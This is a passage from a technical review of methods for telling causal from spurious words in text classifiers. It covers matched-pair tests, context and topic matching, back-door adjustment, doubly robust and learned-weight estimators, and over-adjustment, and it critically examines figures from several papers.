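Paul ranked the words with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. As Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain, the test uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. Let b be the number of pairs in which the review with the word is negative and its partner is positive, and let c be the number of pairs with the opposite pattern. The test statistic is

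χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If the word makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Pairs with matching labels don't count toward the statistic, because they don't show whether the word raises or lowers the label. For the four printed pairs for "said", b and c are both 1, so the statistic is 0.

Paul's paper has a formula of the same shape, (TN − CP)²/(TN + CP), but defines the counts differently. TN is the number of reviews with the word that are negative, and CP is the number of reviews without the word that are positive. These are totals over all the pairs, including pairs with matching labels. The difference matters in the following example of 100 pairs:

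| | Partner positive | Partner negative |
|---|---|---|
| Review with the word positive | 70 | 10 |
| Review with the word negative | 10 | 10 |

The reviews with the word and their partners are both 80% positive, so the word has no apparent effect. The standard statistic is (10 − 10)²/20 = 0. With the printed definitions, TN is 20 and CP is 80, so the statistic is (20 − 80)²/100 = 36. A value that large would occur by chance about twice in a billion tests. *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, which builds on Paul's method, repeats the formula and its definitions.

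Even the correct statistic needs care with rare words. Fagerland and colleagues give a medical example with eight mixed pairs, split seven to one. The p-value is 0.034 with the standard test, 0.070 with an exact version, and 0.039 with a compromise, the mid-p test. The researchers recommend the mid-p test, but also accept the standard test when slightly too many false positives are tolerable.

A large statistic for a common word may only reflect confounding that the matching missed. In the restaurant example with "burger" as the only other word, the 520 pairs would have a statistic of about 43 if the labels within each pair are otherwise independent, so "drive-thru" would look highly significant despite having no effect.

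### The words at the top of each list

Paul compared the matched ranking with the one from an ordinary chi-squared test. These were the top five words in each collection:

| Reviews | Matching | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | great, caring, rude, best, excellent | told, great, rude, best, said |
| Films | great, excellent, wonderful, best, love | worst, bad, and, great, waste |
| Products | excellent, wonderful, great, waste, bad | waste, money, great, worst, best |

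"Told", "said", "and" and "money" disappear from the top five after matching, and words of praise or blame replace them. This is good evidence that context accounted for part of the four words' association with the label. But the lists contain only five words each, and nobody labeled the lower-ranked words to see how many non-causal ones remained.

The matched film list contains only positive words, and Paul noted a similar imbalance among the highest-ranked film words in general. The formula as printed could produce this imbalance. With 100 pairs and half of the partners positive, a word whose reviews are 80% positive would score 12.9, while one whose reviews are 80% negative would score 6.9. The standard test would give both words the same score.

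The fall of "said" is harder to explain with the printed formula. If 70% of the reviews with "said" are negative, the formula gives 100 pairs a score of 3.3 when half of the partners are negative and 16 when 70% are. Closer matching would therefore have raised the score of "said". Paul does not state which counts the code used, so an analyst repeating the method should use the standard test and not assume that the rankings will be the same.

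### Matching on the surrounding words

In their first study, Wang and Culotta compared the contexts of words directly. They took the five words before and the five words after the word of interest and represented them with BERT, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. They then searched for the most similar context around a different word, in a sentence without the original word. The estimated effect is

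τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

where N is the number of sentences that contain the word, yₛ is the label of one of them and yₛ* is the label of its best match. Wang and Culotta coded positive labels as 1 and negative labels as −1, so a pair with opposite labels contributes 2 or −2.

For example, the program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". It matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences were positive, so the pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

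Such pairs are easier to check by eye than two reviews with the same propensity score, but they have two weaknesses. The label applies to the whole sentence, while the match depends on at most ten surrounding words, so the sentence about a "rare" film may be negative because of what comes after "that". The estimate also depends on which word appears in the matched sentence instead. "Cast has a lot of fun with the material" matched "comedy with a lot of unfunny", and the difference in labels reflects both the loss of "fun" and the presence of "unfunny". If the best match for a sentence with "refreshing" had contained "wonderful" instead of "rare", the pair would probably have shown no effect.

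### What the quality of a match adds

Poor matches make an effect estimate almost useless for separating causal from non-causal words. Suppose a word occurs in 20 sentences, 18 of them positive, in a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the average label of the 20 sentences is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. If the best matches are no better than arbitrary sentences, their average label is about 0, so the estimated effect is 0.8 whether the word is "masterpiece" or "spielberg", and it reflects only the word's correlation with the label. Good matches for the "spielberg" sentences would share their favourable context, and the estimate would move towards zero.

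Wang and Culotta found very similar effect estimates for the eight words in their opening plot, which included "masterpiece" and "spielberg". The similarity between the original and matched contexts distinguished the words better, since it was higher for the causal ones. They therefore trained a second logistic regression, a word classifier, to predict whether people would mark a word as causal. Its inputs included:

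- the average similarity of the matches, and the similarity of the five closest ones;
- the similarity of the closest positive sentence and the closest negative one;
- the estimated effect from all matches, from the five closest, and with closer matches counting for more;
- the word's coefficient in the original sentence classifier.

In the word classifier for film reviews, average similarity had a coefficient of 1.3 and the estimated effect had a coefficient of 0.8, with all inputs on the same scale. These coefficients are less reliable as measures of each input's importance because the inputs are correlated: several measure similarity and several measure the effect. But Wang and Culotta also found that the word classifier was less accurate with effect estimates alone than with the full set of inputs.

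One likely reason causal words have closer matches is that words of praise and blame appear in stock phrases such as "it's ___ to see", where many other words fit, while names and topics appear in more specific contexts. If so, the classifier partly learns what kinds of phrase a word appears in, rather than how the word affects the label. It might then misjudge a word such as "movie", which has many close matches but expresses no opinion.

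Wang and Culotta scored the word classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random causal word above a random non-causal one. Guessing scores 0.5. They tested the classifier on held-out words from the collection it was trained on and on words from a related collection. They paired the film reviews with the Kindle reviews, and the toxic comments with the tweets.

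| | Films | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, trained on the same collection | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, trained on the related collection | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| Matched sentences per top word | 24 | 92 | 26 | 27 |

The classifier transfers reasonably well, so labeling 200 to 300 words in one collection can help with another. For Kindle reviews and tweets, training on the other collection even gave better results. (Wang and Culotta's discussion names the tweets as the exception that lost accuracy, but their table shows the loss for the toxic comments.)

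An AUC of 0.7 or 0.8 still leaves many errors in a list of suspect words. Wang and Culotta attribute many of them to causal words that appear too rarely to have good matches. That is plausible for individual words, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Kindle data had more than three times as many matched sentences per word as any other collection and still had the lowest AUC within a single collection.

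### Matching on topics

Another option is to match whole reviews on a few summary features. *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (2020) tested several ways of producing these features, including a topic model, which describes each review as a mixture of themes, such as 40% acting and 60% plot. The researchers matched each review containing the word with the review that had the most similar mixture.

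They began with simulated data, where they knew which feature was causal. Each of 50 datasets had 3,001 features, and the outcome depended on the feature under test and 100 others. They measured how often each method ranked the causal feature above an irrelevant one. Matching with nearly identical twins did so in 78% of cases, matching on 50 summary features in 68%, propensity scores in 55% and matching on the original features in 52%. Lasso regression, which involves no matching, did so in 51%, about the same as guessing.

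The method with 50 summary features had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had built the data from exactly 50 hidden variables. With 10 summary features, it scored only 54%, and an analyst with real reviews doesn't know how many features to use. The 78% score for twins suggests that even excellent matches can leave many mistakes in datasets of 500 examples.

In samples of film reviews, the top five positive words from topic matching were "great", "love", "pleasure", "enjoy" and "hollywood", and the top five negative words were "inaccuracy", "lose", "issue", "complaint" and "terrible". Propensity matching put "thriller", "monster" and "technology" among its top five negative words, which suggests that it had not removed the influence of genre. The advantage of topic matching may not extend beyond the top five, however, because emotional words made up a similar share of the top 100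 for both methods (18.1% for topics and 19.6% for propensity scores, compared with 13.1% for lasso).

The method gave less convincing results on 54 State of the Union addresses, labeled by whether the president's approval rating rose or fell afterwards. "Hitler" was among the top five words for a fall in approval. The name probably identifies speeches from a particular period, and with so few speeches, there may be no closely matching speech from the same years that lacks it.

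### Why effects shrink when other words agree

Good matches can also produce small effect estimates for words that clearly express an opinion. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous". A matched sentence may replace "excellent" with another word but keep "marvelous", so its label is also positive and the pair shows no effect for "excellent".

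They measured this in Kindle reviews, with labels of 0 and 1. For each sentence with a positive word, they counted the other positive words and subtracted the negative ones. For negative words, they did the reverse. The average effects were:

| Surplus of other words on the same side | Effect of a positive word | Effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
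| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

The effect of a positive word more than halves, from about 55 percentage points to 24. The drop is real, because a sentence with three other words of praise is likely to stay positive without the fourth. Likewise, in a logistic regression, a word with a coefficient of 2 raises the probability of a positive label from 50% to 88%, but a second such word raises it only to 98%.

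The shrinking effect becomes a problem when an analyst uses one cut-off for all words. A word that reviewers use mainly in effusive sentences will have a smaller average effect than an equally strong word that is usually the only opinion word in its sentence. The first word may fall below the cut-off and look non-causal. Comparing effects among sentences with a similar number of other opinion words would reduce this problem, but each group would contain fewer sentences.

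### Estimating necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. This requires an additional assumption, called monotonicity: a given word may raise the label in some sentences and leave it unchanged in others, but it must never lower it, or else the reverse must hold in every sentence. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, for the same remaining text. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

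necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁
sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Under monotonicity, adding the word never changes a text from positive to negative, so p₁ − p₀ equals the share of texts that change from negative to positive. Dividing p₁ − p₀ by the share of texts that are positive with the word gives necessity, and dividing it by the share that are negative without the word gives sufficiency. For a negative word, the same calculations apply with the labels swapped.

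When the word with a coefficient of 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, its necessity is 0.43 and its sufficiency is 0.76. If another word with the same coefficient is already present, the first word raises the probability from 88% to 98%, and its necessity falls to 0.10 while its sufficiency rises to 0.85. Necessity shrinks along with the treatment effect, so only sufficiency avoids the problem that Cheng and colleagues set out to solve.

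"Not" violates the monotonicity assumption because it makes a positive label less likely in "not good" and more likely in "not bad". Suppose it changes the probability from 90% to 10% in the first case and from 10% to 90% in the second. Cheng and colleagues' procedure classifies a word as positive or negative by its average effect, then applies the same formula to every sentence containing it. If "not" is classified as positive, the formula gives a necessity of 0.89 for "not bad" and −8 for "not good", but a probability can't be negative. The average would be so low that the procedure would discard "not" as non-causal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that "not", "never" and "hardly" may violate the assumption, but they expect this to affect only a few sentences.

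To estimate p₁ and p₀, they summarized each sentence's BERT representation in 3 to 50 numbers. They then fitted one logistic regression to the sentences with the word and another to those without it. They did this for every top word that appeared in more than ten sentences, so the first regression had only 11 examples for the rarest words. Their algorithm averages necessity over all positive sentences, although the definition covers only those that contain the word.

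They tested the result on Wang and Culotta's human labels. Each method selected as many suspect words as people had marked non-causal, and its accuracy was the share of its selected words that people had marked. The simple versions ranked words directly by their estimates, while the others used the estimates as inputs to a word classifier. The last row of the table gives the expected accuracy of picking labeled words at random.

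| Method | Films | Kindle | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect, simple | 0.348 | 0.445 | 0.421 | 0.625 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, simple | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.289 | 0.611 |
| Treatment effect, word classifier | 0.315 | 0.370 | 0.553 | 0.736 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, word classifier | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
| Random picking | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

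The simple version of necessity and sufficiency did worse than the treatment effect on both toxicity datasets, by one word out of 72 on the tweets and about five out of 40 on the toxic comments. The word classifier did better with necessity and sufficiency on all four datasets, though by only one word on the tweets.

Random picking puts these results in perspective. On the Kindle reviews, all four methods did worse than chance. On the film reviews, only the word classifier with necessity and sufficiency was clearly better. The simple treatment effect was within about three percentage points of chance on three of the four datasets. (The figure of 0.39 for toxic comments uses Cheng and colleagues' count of 63 causal words. Wang and Culotta list 73, which would lower it to 0.35.)

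The Kindle result is also hard to reconcile with Wang and Culotta's AUC of 0.657 on the same human labels, because a classifier with that score would normally beat random picking. Cheng and colleagues' version may have used different inputs or covered different words. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither paper gives a reliable estimate of how well matching sorts the words in book reviews.

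*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later conference paper from the same group, repeats the table of shrinking effects but replaces the four datasets with food reviews and two collections of film reviews. It combines necessity and sufficiency into one score and treats the top-scoring words as causal. This score identified causal words better than four methods based on treatment effects, with an AUC above 0.8 in one of the film collections. However, a language model produced the labels for this test and people checked them, so the results are not directly comparable with those for Wang and Culotta's words. According to the paper, without monotonicity the data can only narrow necessity and sufficiency to a range.

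*Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024) applies the same two probabilities to the features inside a neural classifier and gives more weight to those that score highly. This may improve the classifier, but it is of little use to someone with a list of coefficients because these features don't correspond to single words.

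## Adjusting for confounders with a statistical model

Matching throws away every text that has no good partner, whereas a regression can use all the texts. The analyst includes the confounder in the model and estimates how the label varies with the word while the confounder stays the same. This is easiest when the analyst knows the confounder's value for each text, such as its genre, product, author or date.

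### Back-door adjustment

For a text x, a label y and a confounder z, the standard formula is

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

The sum runs over the values of z, and do(x) means that someone has set the text to x rather than observed it. An ordinary classifier implicitly weights each value of z by its probability given the text. This formula, known as back-door adjustment, instead weights each value by the share of all texts that have it, so a word can no longer change the prediction through its association with the confounder. *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) applied back-door adjustment to text classifiers.

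*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. Because of how the training data was collected, 90% of the women in it smoke but only 50% of the men. Suppose that there are as many women as men, and that 40% of the women and 5% of the men use the word "makeup", whether or not they smoke. Of the people who use the word, 88.9% are women and 85.6% smoke. Of the others, 38.7% are women and 65.5% smoke. "Makeup" therefore seems to raise the chance of smoking by 20 percentage points. With back-door adjustment, the predicted chance is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, with or without the word.

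Statisticians call the 20 points omitted variable bias. In a linear regression, the bias equals the confounder's effect on the label (here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40) multiplied by the difference in the confounder's average between texts with and without the word (0.889 − 0.387 = 0.50). If either number is close to zero, leaving out the confounder adds little bias.

To apply the formula, Landeiro and Culotta add two features to the bag of words, one for each value of the confounder, and fit a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. For a new text, they compute one prediction under each value and average the two. The averaging doesn't change the coefficients, so someone who only wants to read those can stop after fitting the model.

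The penalty can weaken the adjustment because it shrinks the confounder's coefficient just as it shrinks those of the words. Landeiro and Culotta therefore also tried coding the confounder as 10 instead of 1. A coefficient a tenth as large then has the same effect and incurs a hundredth of the penalty, so the model attributes more to the confounder and less to the words correlated with it.

They tested this on 6,000 Twitter users from New York and Los Angeles. The label was the user's city and the confounder was gender, which they inferred from first names. In one test, they selected the training data so that 90% of the New Yorkers were men. With the stronger adjustment, the coefficients of words associated with gender, such as "bff", "makeup" and "leggings", moved close to zero, while the coefficients of "brooklyn", "dodgers" and "freeway" shrank only a little. The adjustment also corrected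 some signs. Without it, a growing share of words pointed to one city in the full data but to the other city both among men and among women, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

The stronger adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when the relation between gender and city differed sharply between training and test data. It was about 2 points less accurate than the best alternative when the relation stayed the same. The gains were smaller for film reviews with the horror genre as the confounder, because few reviews were about horror.

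Landeiro and Culotta aim to predict, and do not present any of this as evidence about causes. Tweeting "brooklyn" doesn't make anyone move to New York, but the word keeps its large coefficient in their Twitter data because the adjustment removes only the influence of gender.

### When the confounder is hard to observe

The method requires the confounder's value for every training text, and errors in those values weaken it. In a test on the Twitter data, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 when the genders were correct, but most of that gain disappeared as Landeiro and Culotta assigned the wrong gender to more users. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) extends the method to confounders that a separate classifier has to predict.

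Analysts can also measure a confounder from the text itself. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) describes doing this with word lists or trained classifiers, for instance to infer people's occupations from their writing. This becomes circular if the measure relies on the word under study. A genre classifier that recognizes horror films by the word "horror" cannot help separate the word's effect from the genre's.

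Some confounders are recorded with the data. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies backdoor adjustment to clinical notes from two institutions, where the confounder is the source of each note.

Adjusting for every available variable can make a classifier worse. In Yelp reviews, adjusting for whether a business sold food improved the F1 score by up to 20% when that variable's relation to the label changed between training and test data, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly hurt performance. A separate classifier could barely predict gender from the review text, so the association between gender and the text, one of the two factors in omitted variable bias, was already small. The extra features mostly made the model more prone to overfitting.

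### Words that add to what the confounders predict

An analyst may want the list of words more than the classifier. Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, look for a list that predicts an outcome beyond what the named confounders already predict. They score a list L by how much it reduces the squared error:

I(L) = E[(Y − E[Y | C])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | C, L])²]

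Here Y is the outcome, C stands for the confounders, and the second term also uses the listed words that occur in the text. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would give better lists lower scores.)

Suppose a model predicts the logarithm of a course's enrolment from its subject and the words in its description. If "future" occurs in half of the descriptions in every subject and is associated with an increase of 0.5 in the outcome, knowing whether it occurs reduces the mean squared error by 0.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. If "chemical" only reveals that a course is in chemistry, it does not reduce the error, because the model already includes the subject.

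Pryzant and colleagues used three collections:

| Texts | Number | Outcome | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US financial regulator | 189,486 | Response within 15 days | Product, type of issue |
| Stanford course descriptions | 141,753 | Enrolment | Subject, level, timetable, exam |
| Health products on Rakuten, a Japanese shopping site | 59,487 | Sales | Price, seller |

They proposed two neural networks for finding such lists. One predicts the outcome from the confounders and then uses the text to improve that prediction. The other learns a representation of the text that predicts the outcome well and the confounders badly. Each network's list consists of the words with the most influence inside it. They compared lists of 150 words from these networks with lists from eight standard methods.

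For the complaints, an ordinary regression without the confounders ranked "wells", "fargo" and "fdcpa" (a law on debt collection) among its top ten words. These three words identify the company or product. The top ten from the first network included "ma'am", "honor", "multiple" and "submitted". For the courses, the ordinary regression selected "programming", "prerequisites" and "chemical", and the second network selected "future", "eating", "research" and "project".

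The new lists were generally more predictive and less correlated with the confounders. But on the course data, the first network did worse than two simpler methods, a regression that included the confounders and a regression on what the confounders left unexplained. Someone with a linear classifier can therefore get much of the benefit by adding the confounders to it.

Pryzant and colleagues interpret the new words as signs of persuasive writing, such as respect for the reader, but some of the words suggest other explanations. "Eating" may attract students because of the course's topic, which can vary within a subject such as biology. The top ten for complaints also included the full stop and the comma. Adding full stops doesn't itself speed up a reply, and the researchers attribute this result to a preference for longer complaints.

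They show that their score can measure a causal effect under strong assumptions. The main one is that, among texts with the same confounders, the choice of text is unrelated to the outcome any given text would produce. The result applies to the text as a whole, so it doesn't establish that any single word on the list has an effect.

### When the rest of the text is the confounder

Often the analyst cannot name everything that influences both the word and the label. The usual answer is to treat the rest of the text as the confounder, on the grounds that the other words reveal the genre, the topic and the writer's style. Feder and colleagues set out what any such estimate has to assume:

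- The rest of the text captures everything that influences both the word's presence and the label.
- Texts of every kind occur both with and without the word (overlap).
- The treatment is the same thing in every text, with no hidden versions that have different effects.

The simplest estimator is an outcome model. The analyst trains a classifier g on the word T and the remaining text X, predicts each text's label with the word and without it, and averages the differences:

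(1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)]

If g is a bag-of-words logistic regression, this only converts the word's coefficient into an average change in probability. A neural network can use context, but it can give the word too much weight for the same reasons a linear model can.

Another approach reweights the texts until the word is unrelated to everything else. Suppose "love" occurs in 80 of 100 reviews of romantic films and 10 of 100 reviews of war films, and raises the chance of a positive label by 10 percentage points in both genres.

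| Reviews | Number | Positive | Propensity score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic, with "love" | 80 | 72 | 0.8 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Romantic, without "love" | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| War, with "love" | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| War, without "love" | 90 | 36 | 0.1 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 |

The raw gap is 77/90 − 52/110, or 38 percentage points. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each review's count by the probability, given its genre, that it would have the word if it does, or lack it if it doesn't. After weighting, the reviews with "love" count as 100 reviews of romantic films and 100 of war films, and so do the reviews without it. The weighted positive shares are (72 × 1.25 + 5 × 10)/200 = 70% with the word and (16 × 5 + 36 × 1.11)/200 = 60% without it, which gives the correct effect of 10 points.

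A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the outcome model and adds a weighted average of that model's errors:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)] + (1/n) Σ αᵢ(Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ, Tᵢ))

For a text with the word, α is its inverse-propensity weight, and for a text without the word, α is minus that weight. Suppose the outcome model ignores genre and predicts 85.6% for every review with "love" and 47.3% for every review without it. It then estimates an effect of 38.3 points. But its predictions are too high for war films with "love" and too low for romantic films without it, and the weighted errors come to −28.3 points. Adding these to the model's estimate gives 10 points again. If the outcome model were right and the weights wrong, the errors would average out to zero, so the correction would not bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore accurate if either the outcome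 model or the weights are right.

### Poor overlap

The weights become a problem when a word almost never occurs in some kind of text. If "love" occurred in only one of the 100 reviews of war films, that review would have a weight of 100 and stand for half of the collection. Changing its label from negative to positive would raise the estimate by 50 percentage points. If "love" occurred in none of them, the propensity score would be zero and there would be no review to weight.

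Overlap violations are likely with text, because the more of the text the analyst adjusts for, the better it predicts whether the word being studied is present. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study the extreme case, in which the treatment is a property of the whole text, such as politeness. The full text determines whether a message is polite, so every propensity score is 0 or 1.

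One method adjusts for less of the information in each text. A neural network reduces the text to two predicted outcomes, one if the text is polite and one if it is rude. This keeps what matters for the outcome and discards details that only indicate whether the text is polite, so polite and rude texts can have the same pair of predictions. The propensity score then depends on two numbers instead of thousands of words.

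In simulations based on 10,685 Amazon reviews, 95% confidence intervals from an outcome model contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The intervals from Gui and Veitch's method contained it 57% to 87% of the time, depending on the setting, so they were still too narrow.

Gui and Veitch also applied the method to complaints sent to the same US financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days, but the adjusted estimate was that politeness raised the chance by 20.0 points. A positive effect is plausible, but the adjustment moved the estimate by about 24 points and reversed its sign, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how well the network captured the confounders.

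A different remedy is to learn the weights without estimating propensity scores. The correct weighting function α has a useful property, which follows from a result called the Riesz representation theorem. For any reasonable function f of the text,

E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] = E[α(X, T) f(X, T)]

The goal is a function a that is as close as possible to α, so we would like to minimize E[(α − a)²]. Expanding the square gives E[α²] − 2E[αa] + E[a²]. The first term doesn't depend on a, so we can drop it. By the property above, the middle term equals −2E[a(X, 1) − a(X, 0)]. What remains to minimize is

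E[a(X, T)² − 2(a(X, 1) − a(X, 0))]

which contains nothing unknown. For romantic reviews with "love", the part of this expression that involves their weight is 0.8a² − 2a, and it is smallest at a = 1.25, the same weight as before. With plenty of data the two methods therefore agree. With little data, a network trained in this way never divides by a tiny probability, so it is less prone to extreme weights. It still has to guess wherever comparable texts are missing.

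Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, used these learned weights in a doubly robust estimator. They tested it on online comments by planting an artificial word with a known effect on toxicity and making the word's presence depend on the rest of the comment. These are the average errors, in percentage points, for a true effect of 50 points, with two language models as the basis of the estimator:

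| Estimator | DistilBERT, 1% overlap | DistilBERT, 10% overlap | BERT, 1% overlap | BERT, 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 17.0 | 7.5 | 20.4 | 11.6 |
| Doubly robust, propensity scores | 61.9 | 17.1 | 47.3 | 13.2 |
| Doubly robust, learned weights | 15.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

When overlap was poor, adjusting with propensity scores gave a much worse estimate than no correction. The learned weights did well with BERT, but with the smaller DistilBERT they hardly helped at 1% overlap.

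For real words in the comments, the estimated effects on toxicity were 22.3 points for "gay", 14.6 for "racist", 5.8 for "hate" and 0.1 for "guys". Bansal and Sharma suggest that the figure for "gay" reflects bias among the people who labeled the comments. It could also reflect confounding that the model missed, since comments that mention gay people may be hostile in ways the network did not detect. The true effects are unknown, so we can't tell from the estimates which explanation is right.

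### The case of "love"

In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) adapted this method to measure the effect of a single word on the sentiment of film reviews. In the IMDB collection, reviews containing "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive than those without it. After adjusting for the rest of the review, they estimated the word's effect at 2.9 points. The estimate ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 points over three training runs that differed in one setting. This range shows sensitivity to that setting and is not a confidence interval.

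Frees and Pollack's network passes each review through DistilBERT with fixed parameters. One linear layer on top predicts the sentiment and another predicts the weights. They tried training the two layers together and in alternation. To check the estimates, they put an irrelevant word such as "asparagus" or "cranberry" in front of half of the reviews and flipped labels until the word had a chosen effect.

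| Planted effect | Trained together: average estimate | Average error, as a share of the effect | Trained in alternation: average estimate | Average error, as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.474 | 11% | −0.387 | 23% |
| −0.25 | −0.274 | 10% | −0.319 | 28% |
| +0.25 | +0.271 | 20% | +0.200 | 20% |
| +0.50 | +0.465 | 22% | +0.375 | 25% |

Frees and Pollack chose alternation for the real reviews because its results varied less between runs, although its errors were mostly larger. Its average absolute error ranged from 5 to 13 percentage points, which is more than the estimated effect of 2.9 points for "love". Errors might be smaller for smaller effects, but they did not test this by planting an effect of 3 points or of zero.

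The tests also leave out confounding, which is the main difficulty. Frees and Pollack chose at random which reviews received the planted word, so comparing the reviews with and without it would have given the right answer. The tests show that the network can recover a large effect, but not that it can separate an effect from confounding. Frees and Pollack's claim that their errors are two to three times smaller than Bansal and Sharma's is weak because Bansal and Sharma's data did contain confounding. The comparison also uses only the DistilBERT results, not the much better ones with BERT.

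The estimates depended heavily on the choice of network. When a more complex layer predicted the sentiment, a planted effect of +0.50 was estimated as +0.03 with joint training, and one of −0.25 was estimated as +0.25 with alternation. When the researchers also trained part of DistilBERT, some estimates fell outside the range −1 to 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. On toxic comments, the unmodified method overestimated planted effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3. An analyst without planted effects to check against would not know which of these networks to trust.

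It is also unclear what the 2.9 points measure. The program creates a version with the word by putting "love" in front of the review, which produces text that nobody would write, and a version without it by masking the word wherever it appears. It also counts "beloved" and "lover" as "love". The ten examples in the paper include the film title *Love Actually*, a character who "falls in love" and a reviewer who is a "thriller-lover". This conflicts with the assumption that the treatment has no hidden versions, because "I loved this" and "the girl he loves" should affect a reader's judgement differently. An average over such uses could be small even if "love" has a large effect when the writer applies it to the film.

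Frees and Pollack acknowledge that the overlap assumption fails. No two long reviews differ by only one word, so the estimate relies on DistilBERT to treat different reviews as comparable. They also estimated the effect for just the reviews that already contained "love" and got −0.66 points. They distrust that figure because their way of planting effects was unsuitable for this quantity, which left them without a valid test of the method.

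Their examples support the general direction of the result. Most uses of "love" in the positive reviews had nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion of the film, so the word probably indicates less about that opinion than the raw 18.4 points suggest. But the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 2.9.

### Over-adjustment

Part of the drop from 18.4 points may come from adjusting for the review's other opinion words rather than for confounders such as genre. A reviewer who liked a film may write "love", "wonderful" and "best" for the same reason, so holding "wonderful" and "best" fixed would remove much of the opinion that "love" expresses.

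This effect alone can produce a drop of similar size. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, and "love" occurs in 50% of the positive ones and 32% of the negative ones, regardless of genre. Reviews with "love" are then positive 61% of the time and the others 42% of the time, a gap of 19 percentage points. Now suppose the remaining words correctly indicate the reviewer's opinion in 95% of reviews. When those words look favourable, 96.7% of reviews with "love" are positive, compared with 93.3% of reviews without it. When they look unfavourable, the shares are 7.6% and 3.7%. The gap shrinks to between 3 and 4 points, even though genre has no effect in this example.

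Whether adjusting for the other opinion words is a mistake depends on the question. If raters label finished texts and the analyst wants to know what one word adds to the rest of the review, the other opinion words should stay fixed. The effect will then be small wherever those words already determine the label, as it was for matched sentences with several words of praise. If the analyst wants to know whether "love" expresses approval, the same adjustment obscures the answer. It would also make "masterpiece" look unimportant in any collection where reviewers who use it praise the film in other ways too.

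A related mistake is to adjust for the consequences of a word. A customer who writes "refund" may go on to mention a receipt and an unanswered email, and those details may also influence a rater. Holding them fixed removes the part of the word's effect that passes through them. Back-door adjustment excludes any variable that the treatment influences, but in a finished text it is hard to tell which words led to which.

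Ideally, the analyst would adjust for words about the genre and leave out words of opinion, but finding out which words express an opinion is often the purpose of the analysis. Named confounders such as genre and release date avoid this problem because they exist before anyone reviews the film. It therefore makes sense to fit the model twice, once adjusting only for the named confounders and once adjusting for all the other words as well. If the coefficient of "love" falls sharply after adjusting for genre, genre explains much of the association. If it falls only after adjusting for the other words, the cause could be an unnamed confounder or over-adjustment, and the analyst cannot tell which from the regression.

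## Changing the word and labelling the text again

Matching and statistical adjustment both estimate the label that a text would have had without a certain word. The closest thing to an experiment on a single word is to have an editor write that text and then label it again. If the editor replaces "boring" with "interesting" in a sentence about a free book, the topic and author stay the same, so neither can explain a change in the label.

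The meaning of the experiment's result depends on where the new label comes from. A person can read the edited text and label it, a researcher can assume the label from the kind of edit, or a trained classifier can predict it. Only a label from a person who reads the edited text measures the word's effect on a reader. A predicted label measures how the classifier responds to the edit, and in a linear classifier that response just reflects the coefficients. Editing a review can't change the stars its reviewer already gave, so even with ratings data the experiment measures how readers judge the text.

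### Reviews that people rewrote to reverse the label

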